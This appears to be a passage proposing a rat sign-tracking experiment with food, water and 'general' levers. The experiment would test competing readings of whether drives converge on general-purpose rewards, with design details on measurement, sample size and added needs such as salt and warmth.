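The test is whether the general lever keeps more of its pull than the other three. A strong response to the general lever wouldn't be enough, because the food lever might keep its pull too, as the lever did in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*. The same paper suggests that a rat that licks a lever may move it less than a rat that bites it. Counting presses could make the water lever seem less attractive than it is, so the researchers should count contacts on video instead.

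The experiment would also need a fairly large group of rats. Meyer and colleagues found 29 sign-trackers among 47 rats tested with a single lever, and some rats in this experiment would probably sign-track for food but not for water.

If rats' response to the general lever were between their responses to the food and water levers, and they lost interest in all three together, that would count against the convergent-drive reading. If fed and watered rats worked much harder for the general lever than for any other, that would count against the scattered-attachments reading. Planning alone couldn't explain that second result, because the rats gain nothing from the lever. A weak response to the general lever wouldn't count against the planning reading, which is about agents that can plan further ahead than rats probably can.

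To address the objection that two needs are too few, the researchers could train other rats with a general lever that also came before salt when the rats were salt-deprived, or warmth when they were cold. If the lever didn't attract rats more strongly when it signaled rewards for more needs, the comparison with money would be much harder to defend.
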